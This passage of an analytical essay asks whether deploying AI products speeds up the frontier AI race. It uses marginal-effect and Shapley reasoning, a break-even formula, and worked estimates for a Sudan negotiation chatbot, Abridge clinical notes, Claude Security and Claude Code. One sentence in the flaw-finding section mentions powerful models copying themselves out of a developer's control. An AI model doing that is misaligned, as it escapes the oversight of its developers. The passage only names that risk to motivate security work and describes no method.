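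According to Philosophy, et cetera's *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky also thinks that people who appeal to expected value are relying either on an extremely small chance of making a big difference or on a chance of making only a tiny one. She has questioned whether every case has a threshold. Kagan argues that every case must, because a victim who feels nothing with no switches on, and agony with a thousand on, has to feel some change at one of the steps in between.

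This part of the dispute matters less for the race, because the race involves dates and data centres rather than feelings. Anthropic either leases a site or doesn't, and a model that arrives two hours early is still early if nobody notices. How much those two hours matter is a separate question, but they could have a tiny chance of deciding something very important, such as whether a researcher finds a dangerous flaw in time.

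### What would show how much slack there is

For AI, a lot depends on how many triggers lie within the range of plausible revenue. Richard's sales could vary by about 2,000 shirts, and that range contained no trigger. A frontier developer's revenue is much harder to predict, since Anthropic's grew by 144% in one quarter and 47% in the next. If a developer's planners think 2028 revenue could be anywhere between $100 billion and $300 billion, and would order another site for each extra $1 billion, the range contains about 200 triggers. A $10 million contract then has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of crossing one, wherever the total ends up.

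Spare capacity can also grow with demand. If Richard printed a third more shirts than he had sold the month before, each sale would add one and a third shirts to the next print run. Similarly, a developer that keeps 20% more capacity than it expects to need can serve a new customer with spare chips this month, but next year it will want 20% more than a total that includes that customer.

Several kinds of evidence would help to settle how a particular developer behaves:

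- The rule it uses for orders. If it multiplies forecast revenue by some factor, Kagan's average is about right. If it buys everything that suppliers can deliver, extra revenue adds nothing until supply loosens. Budolfson describes American ranchers who lease public grazing land and raise as many cattle as their permits allow, whatever happens to the price of beef.
- Whether the slack ever runs out. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-notice rentals in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that it had no reliable slack then. Rented chips probably also come in much smaller lumps than a new site.
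- How orders changed after a surprise. Someone with a developer's internal forecasts could check whether it ordered more after quarters in which revenue beat them, and less after quarters in which revenue fell short. Outsiders could do a rougher version of this with published revenue and commitments.
- Decisions that are close to the edge. If Anthropic is undecided in early 2027 about keeping its SpaceX contracts, a moderate amount of revenue could tip the decision, as if a shopper could see that the butcher had sold 24 chickens.

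Budolfson seems closer to right about the next few quarters, because Anthropic buys most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead. Over three years or more, the average is a better guess, since the company will have revised its orders many times in response to revenue that nobody could forecast well. The main exception would be a long physical shortage in which developers buy every chip they can get.

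### Two ways to share the credit

A party's marginal effect is the difference it makes, given what everyone else does. Its Shapley value is the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could have arrived.

Suppose a frontier developer, a software vendor and a national health service launch an AI triage system that brings forward some capability by 12 days. If the vendor stays out, the health service buys a plainer system from the developer, and the effect is 6 days. If the health service stays out, the vendor sells to private clinics, and the effect is 3 days. No other combination has any effect. (All of these numbers are invented.)

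The three parties can arrive in six orders. The vendor adds 6 days in the two orders where it arrives last, 3 days in the one where it arrives second, after the developer, and nothing in the other three. Its Shapley value is the average, 15 divided by 6, or 2.5 days.

| Party | Marginal effect (days) | Shapley value (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 12 | 5.5 |
| Health service | 9 | 4 |
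| Vendor | 6 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 27 | 12 |

Unlike the marginal effects, the Shapley values add up to the actual total of 12 days. This appeals to anyone who wants to avoid double counting, but Shapley values are a poor guide to decisions, because a vendor that withdrew would change the date by 6 days, not 2.5.

Parfit's rescue missions show that judging an action by one's share of the total benefit can lead to the wrong choice. In one, four people are enough to save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people alone. If she joins, her share is 20 lives, more than the ten she could save elsewhere, but the miners would have survived without her and the ten die. In another, all four potential rescuers are needed to save the hundred, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere instead. Her share of the hundred is only 25, but if she leaves, the hundred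 die. The Shapley values are also 20 and 25, because everyone's role is the same, so a rescuer who chose by Shapley value would be wrong both times.

Judging by marginal effects has a weakness too, since it can leave no one responsible for a joint result. Suppose two foundations fund the same project, and each would have paid for all of it if the other had not. The marginal effect of each is zero, so both can deny responsibility for the project. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. In Parfit's starker version, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither shooter changes whether he dies.

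A developer deciding on one launch should therefore use its marginal effect, including how rivals would react. So should a vendor.

A foundation should assess the marginal effect of its whole portfolio. If it funds two applications that compete for the same customers, it can't call one replaceable because the other would have won them. If it shares projects with other funders, Shapley values are a fair way to divide credit and blame in its reports, so that five funders don't each claim credit for every patient helped or each deny responsibility for the effect on the race. The funders should also talk to one another before they commit. Parfit thought that someone who has made the best choice she could on her own should still ask whether she could have persuaded a group to do something better.

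When a government decides for its whole health service, the marginal effect is close to the category effect. Shapley values are useful if it wants to divide a bill. If officials put the cost of the race effect at $1 million a day, they could use Shapley values to collect $12 million for safety research: $5.5 million from the developer, $4 million from the health service's budget and $2.5 million from the vendor. Charging each of them for their marginal effect would raise $27 million.

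### How large are the categories?

What matters for the revenue chain is the money a category brings in after the cost of serving its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published studies that measure usage by sorting samples of conversations by subject, but conversations are a weak guide to that money. ChatGPT's first 100 million or so users paid nothing for it, while Anthropic's 250 or so largest customers paid it at least $2.5 billion in a year, as much as 10 million people would pay at $20 a month.

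The table shows a hypothetical developer's conversations and revenue. The developer charges most for coding because programmers use expensive models for long sessions, while most people who ask about a rash pay nothing.

| Use | Share of conversations | Revenue per conversation | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions from the public | 6% | 0.2 cents | 0.4% |
| Hospital software | 1% | 10 cents | 3% |
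| Scientific research | 3% | 5 cents | 5% |
| Coding | 10% | 20 cents | 65% |
| Everything else | 80% | 1 cent | 26% |

Judged by shares of revenue, coding would have 17 times the effect of health, before counting any help that better coding tools give to AI research itself. If the developer has Anthropic's first-half revenue and research budget, and the central guesses about the chain hold, the revenue shares give about two and a half days of progress a year from health and about six weeks from coding. Health accounts for 7% of the conversations here and coding for 10%. Treating those percentages as shares of revenue would give about 5 days from health and 7 from coding, making the two look similar.

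Usage and revenue can even move in opposite directions. When Opus 5.5 made tasks about 40% cheaper, Anthropic's customers could run 50% more of them and still pay less.

A vendor can often make a better estimate from her own accounts. If she pays a developer $10 million a year and has 4% of the market for medical notes, the whole market pays developers about $250 million a year, provided her competitors use similar models and pay similar prices. On the central guesses, that spending adds about 13 hours of progress a year.

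The vendor also has to decide which category her work belongs to, and she can make the total look tiny by choosing a narrow one, such as note-taking software for heart clinics. The category should include every deployment that her argument would excuse. If she says that her software does a lot of good for each dollar that reaches a developer, the argument covers other software that does the same, and she can add up the fees and benefits of all of it. If she says only that her contract is small, the argument covers nearly every Anthropic customer, including those who use Claude to write spam.

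## Weighing the remaining race effect against the benefit: four worked assessments

Software that does a lot of good for each dollar it sends to a frontier developer may still do too little to justify its effect on the race. Forethought proposes weighing the expected benefit of having the application earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if powerful AI arrived slightly later because nobody had pursued the application.

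Forethought leaves this comparison in words, but it is easy to put into numbers. Let $M$ be the number of months by which a deployment brings its benefit forward, and $V$ the net value of each of those months. Let $D$ be the number of days by which it speeds up the race, and $K$ the cost of each day. The deployment breaks even when

$$M V = D K, \quad\text{so the break-even price of a day is}\quad K^* = \frac{M V}{D}$$

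If an application arrives six months early, does $10 million of good a month and speeds up the race by half a day, its early arrival does $60 million of good. Building it is worthwhile if speeding up the race by a day does less than $120 million of harm.

The formula gives every month the same value, which is often wrong. A tool for verifying treaties is far more useful a month before the negotiators need it than a month after. Forethought also expects that we will lose more by forgoing useful applications as AI does more of the important work, so a deployment that fails the test in 2026 could pass in 2028.

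### What a day of faster AI costs

People disagree far more about $K$ than about anything else in the formula. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and each life is valued at $1 million, for a total loss of $8 quadrillion. A relaxed reader might think that slowing AI by a year would lower the chance of that catastrophe by one in a million, while a worried reader might put the reduction at one in a thousand. A day's delay is then worth about $22 million to the first reader and $22 billion to the second.

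Neither figure is extreme. Both would rise if we counted future generations and fall if we counted the diseases that advanced AI might cure. Some people would consider an earlier date a gain, so they would have no harm from the race effect to weigh against the benefit.

On the central guesses in the revenue chain, $100 million that a developer would not otherwise have received buys it about ten hours of progress. Each such dollar therefore has a race cost of about 9 cents on the relaxed reader's assumptions and about $93 on the worried reader's. These figures are too high if the developer isn't in the lead. They also leave out race intensity, so a reader who fears that a launch will make rivals cut safety testing would need to add something for that.

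At the worried reader's price, a deployment that sends a developer only $10,000 a year fails the test if it does less than $930,000 of good.

### A negotiation tool from a small non-profit

Akord AI is a chatbot from the non-profit Conflict Dynamics International for people working on peace in Sudan. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) reported that it drew on 1,500 documents, with a focus on past peace agreements, and aimed to help young people without access to practical guidance on negotiating. The library has since grown to more than 3,000 items in English and Arabic, according to the Center for Intercultural Dialogue's *Peace by Prompt*. The Public International Law & Policy Group offers mediators similar tools, and its *AI Agent Suite* lists ten assistants in use and fourteen planned.

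Akord's user numbers and model costs don't seem to be public, so this estimate relies on guesses. Suppose 2,000 people each ask 500 questions a year, and each question sends the model 20,000 tokens (fragments of words) of retrieved documents and gets 1,000 back. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens sent and $20 per million received, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Each question then costs 10 cents, and the year's bill is $100,000.

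Companies have little reason to build a chatbot for Sudanese mediators, so the estimate of its race effect can't be lowered on the grounds that someone else would have built it anyway. If nobody else would have built one for two years, the tool speeds up its developer by a total of about 73 seconds. It needs very little computing, and rival developers would learn nothing from it. A hundred such tools would speed up their developer by about an hour a year.

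For the relaxed reader, the 73 seconds cost about $19,000, and almost any benefit outweighs that. For the worried reader, they cost about $19 million, which is equivalent to 19 lives. Suppose the war kills 10,000 people a year (a round number for the arithmetic) and the tool has a 1 in 200 chance of ending it six months sooner. The tool then saves 25 lives in expectation, so it passes narrowly.

That chance may well be optimistic. Atalan thinks AI can credibly assist mediators but not replace their judgment, and recommends starting with a narrow pilot that simulates scenarios (*AI and the Future of Mediation*). So the worried reader's verdict depends much more on whether the tool helps mediators than on how much is spent on its model.

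The value placed on a day matters less for negotiation tools that could slow the race. Forethought hopes that automated negotiation will help AI companies and governments find alternatives to racing, and *Design sketches for a more sensible world* describes hypothetical trusted neutral systems that could work out complicated bargains in minutes from confidential information. If a tool loses 73 seconds but has a better than 1 in 200,000 chance of bringing about a six-month slowdown, it saves more time on average than it loses. The loss and the gain are both measured in days, so $K$ cancels out and the two readers agree.

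Such a tool could also do harm by helping a small clique keep power or helping someone make credible threats. *Defense-favoured coordination tech* calls speeding up this technology indiscriminately "somewhat fraught". For this kind of deployment, the possibility that $V$ is negative is a bigger worry than the race effect.

### Clinical notes

Abridge records conversations between doctors and patients and drafts the medical notes. Abridge (2026) says it serves more than 300 American health systems and will support over 100 million conversations this year. Sacra's *Abridge* estimates that the company's yearly revenue reached $100 million in May 2025, at about $2,500 per clinician. Abridge publishes results from using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so its software runs at least partly on a frontier model.

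Most of Abridge's revenue doesn't go to OpenAI. As a guess, each conversation might take 50,000 tokens in and 5,000 out, including the patient's records and several rounds of checking. At the Opus 5.5 price, the model bill would then be about 30 cents a conversation, or $30 million a year. The bill may be rising, because in April Abridge added an assistant that answers clinicians' medical questions, and by August the number of questions per clinician had tripled in two months.

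Abridge is easy to replace. Microsoft sells a direct rival, and Nabla, Ambience, Freed and others sell cheaper or more specialised products. Sacra estimates that Abridge is three to six months ahead of some of them in connecting to hospital records systems. Without Abridge, then, half of its clinicians would plausibly use a rival product on a similar model for six months, while the other half typed their own notes. On that assumption, Abridge is responsible for $7.5 million of extra fees, worth about 46 minutes.

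The benefit depends on how much time doctors save. Abridge reports that a deployment to more than 800 providers saved them 30 minutes a day. Suppose 50,000 clinicians save that much on 200 days a year, and an hour of their time is worth $100. After paying for the software, each gains $7,500 a year. Half of them would gain about $94 million in total over six months, which gives a break-even price of roughly $3 billion a day. The relaxed reader should approve easily, but the worried reader should not.

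A better estimate of the time saved could change the worried reader's mind. Sacra repeats a claim that such software saves up to three hours a day, six times the earlier estimate. If every clinician saved three hours, the break-even price would be about $23 billion, just above the worried reader's price. But some of the advertised gains aren't benefits to society. Abridge says that one customer documented 14% more diagnoses that insurers use to set payments. Better records may help patients, but much of that gain is money moving from insurers to hospitals.

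The signal is small now, even when a large hospital group signs up. Ten vendors of Abridge's size would together add about 15 hours a year if half their fees would have come anyway.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

Anthropic offers its business customers Claude Security in a public beta. According to Sacra, Claude Security searches a company's code for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes. Anthropic also gives selected users in cybersecurity and the life sciences restricted access to Mythos 5.1, which uses the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.1 but has different safeguards.

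Neither product's revenue seems to be public, so suppose a tool of this kind earns its developer $200 million a year. Suppose also that without it, half of its customers would use a rival's tool and the rest would wait six months. The extra fees are then $50 million, which would speed up the race by about five hours.

The signal probably matters more than the fees, because frontier developers compete directly in this market. The earlier estimates for a launch one-hundredth as surprising as ChatGPT ranged from two to 27 hours. A middle value of 12 hours, rounded up to allow for techniques that carry over into AI research, gives a total of one day.

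If the tool saves its customers $200 million a month compared with the rival or with waiting, the benefit over six months is $1.2 billion, and the break-even price is the same. The tool passes for the relaxed reader but fails by a factor of 18 for the worried one.

Who buys the tool matters a lot to the worried reader. Forethought includes information security among its priorities because it could stop powerful models from spreading, or from copying themselves out of a developer's control, and so make it easier to agree not to race. If a tool that protects a frontier developer has a 1% chance of preventing a theft that would have sped up the race by more than 100 days, it more than offsets the one day by which the tool itself speeds up the race. Protecting an online shop has no such benefit. The worried reader could reasonably support selling the tool to AI companies, cloud providers and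 defence agencies and oppose selling it to anyone else, though such a narrow market might not pay for its development.

The restricted market also helps because a flaw-finder is equally useful to attackers. Defenders benefit only when someone installs the fix, so a tool that reports 10,000 flaws to people with time to fix 500 may do less good than a slower one.

### General coding agents

In February, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Code, its coding agent, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, more than double the rate at the start of January. Weekly users had also doubled. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* estimated revenue of $2 billion for Cursor, an independent coding product, and $1 billion for OpenAI's Codex in January. These figures overlap because Cursor spends part of its revenue on other companies' models.

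Anthropic's revenue has grown several times over since then, and VentureBeat called the company's rise largely "a single-product story" about Claude Code. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. If coding makes up half of Anthropic's revenue, it brings in about $16 billion a year at the first-half rate. On the central guesses, that revenue adds 33 days of progress a year.

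Replaceability does little to strengthen the argument. Claude Code came out in February 2025, and OpenAI released its own coding agents in April and May. Without Claude Code, programmers might have had something similar about three months later, or later if OpenAI was hurrying to catch up. But a shorter wait would reduce the benefit about as much as the race effect.

Coding agents could also speed up AI research directly, and Anthropic plans for them to. Mowshowitz read its prospectus as saying that the core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company counts its reliance on its own models among the risks, since flaws could pass from one model to the next. But Anthropic's own engineers would use Claude to write code even if nobody outside could buy it. Outside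 customers are responsible for only part of this effect, through their fees, their feedback and the incentive they give the company to improve its models' programming.

The usual argument for coding agents is that they raise productivity. Suppose each dollar spent on them produces $3 of value, a net gain of $2. If half of the spending and half of the gain would have happened anyway, the deployment adds about $16 billion of net benefit and speeds up the race by 33 days. It breaks even if each day of acceleration does about $500 million of harm.

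The worried reader should reject coding agents, because the harm from their race effect is more than 40 times their benefit. For the relaxed reader, a 33-day speedup costs only about $720 million, so coding agents pass comfortably, and would still pass if their direct help to AI research made the race effect ten times as large. Their race effect is not negligible, however, so someone who thinks delay adds little safety can defend them only by arguing that speeding up AI by a month doesn't matter much.

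The $3 is also open to doubt. According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), 40% of nearly 1,000 companies surveyed by the consultancy Bain had cut costs by less than 10% with AI. The survey covered AI in general, and a company can gain from better software without cutting costs. But if customers gain only as much as they pay, the net benefit is zero and coding agents fail at any positive price.

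### The four side by side

The benefits and most of the fees in this table are guesses, and each benefit could be wrong by a factor of ten.

| | Negotiation tool | Clinical notes | Flaw-finding for defenders | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Akord AI | Abridge | Claude Security | Claude Code |
| Comparison world | Nothing similar for two years | Half use a rival, half wait six months | Half use a rival, half wait six months | Half of a year's spending happens anyway |
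| Fees to developers a year | $100,000 | $30 million | $200 million | $16 billion (Anthropic only) |
| Computing to serve customers a year | $15,000 | $4.5 million | $30 million | $2.4 billion |
| Signal to investors and rivals | None | Small | Possibly larger than the fees | Moderate, since rivals already sell their own |
| Race effect | 73 seconds | 46 minutes | 1 day | 33 days |
| Net benefit | $25 million | $94 million | $1.2 billion | $16 billion |
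| Break-even price of a day | $30 billion | $3 billion | $1.2 billion | $500 million |
| Relaxed reader ($22 million a day) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Worried reader ($22 billion a day) | Passes narrowly | Fails | Fails, unless it protects AI developers | Fails |

Someone who thinks a year's delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 would value a day of delay at about $2.2 billion, and would approve the first two deployments and reject the others. The gap between clinical notes and flaw-finding is much smaller than the error in the guesses, so their order could easily be wrong. Negotiation tools and coding agents differ by a factor of 60, so better data is less likely to reverse their order.

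Size doesn't explain the ranking. For each extra dollar that reaches a developer, the negotiation tool produces $125 of benefit, flaw-finding $24, clinical notes about $12 and coding agents $2. However, the signal removes most of flaw-finding's advantage.

### Choices that reduce the race effect

A builder can change which side of the line a deployment falls on, usually at some cost in quality or reach.

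**Using an open-weight model** removes nearly all of the fees to frontier developers, but the model is often weaker. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT, 2026) scored six chatbots out of 100 on their advice about conflicts. ChatGPT got 47.0 and Claude 42.0, while DeepSeek and Mistral, whose makers release open-weight models, got 31.6 and 30.2. But Google's Gemini got only 30.6, so paying a frontier developer doesn't guarantee better advice. The average score rose from 26.7 to 37.1 in a year, which suggests that a weaker model may be only a year or two behind.

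If an open-weight model made the negotiation tool a third less useful, its benefit would fall from $25 million to about $17 million. The relaxed reader should keep the frontier model. The worried reader should switch, because subtracting $19 million for the race effect leaves the frontier version worth only about $6 million. The loss in usefulness may also be less than a third. Bruderlein, Gajos and Pan (2024) designed tools with 32 humanitarian negotiators, who got more from flexible tools for exploring options and their risks than from direct strategy recommendations. The negotiators also tolerated occasional errors. A weaker model can probably lay out options better than it can choose among them.

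Commercial products can work this way too. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Sacra notes that American companies will host Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 without keeping customers' data, which matters to hospitals. Some race effect remains, because the hosting company still needs chips and a popular product built on Kimi helps Moonshot's reputation.

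**Using an older or smaller model.** Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5 and a fifth as much as Fable 5.1, so a builder who moves routine steps to it cuts the fees for those steps by half or by 80%. The smaller model may make more mistakes, so someone has to test which steps it can handle. For medical notes, that means paying clinicians to check a sample, and the saving could disappear if they have to correct more notes.

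**Using less computing.** The negotiation chatbot would cost 6 cents a question instead of 10 if it sent the model half as much text, but it might then miss a relevant clause in an old peace agreement. Storing text that many questions share is a safer way to save money, because the answers don't change and the developer charges less for reused input. There is more room to save on coding agents, since they can make dozens of calls for one task.

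**Avoiding an exclusive contract.** A builder who can change suppliers gives up volume discounts and has to test the product on two models, but she gains protection if a supplier cuts off access or becomes a competitor. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) quotes a software executive who said that when Anthropic was ordered in the summer to block foreign nationals from its top models, it had to switch them off for everyone. Teams that had planned for losing a supplier barely noticed. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

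Spellbook's move did little to slow the race because the money went to another frontier developer. A fallback reduces the race effect only if it is an open-weight or older model that the builder would use.

**A builder can avoid showing off the model it uses.** Abridge advertises that GPT-5.5 improved its notes by 25% on one of its own measures of specificity. It could report the improvement without naming the model, and hospitals would learn nearly as much. This may be harder for a small builder, because model developers reward publicity. Anthropic has put $100 million into a partner programme that pays for training, technical support and joint marketing. A non-profit that turned down such help to avoid advertising a model might reach fewer mediators.
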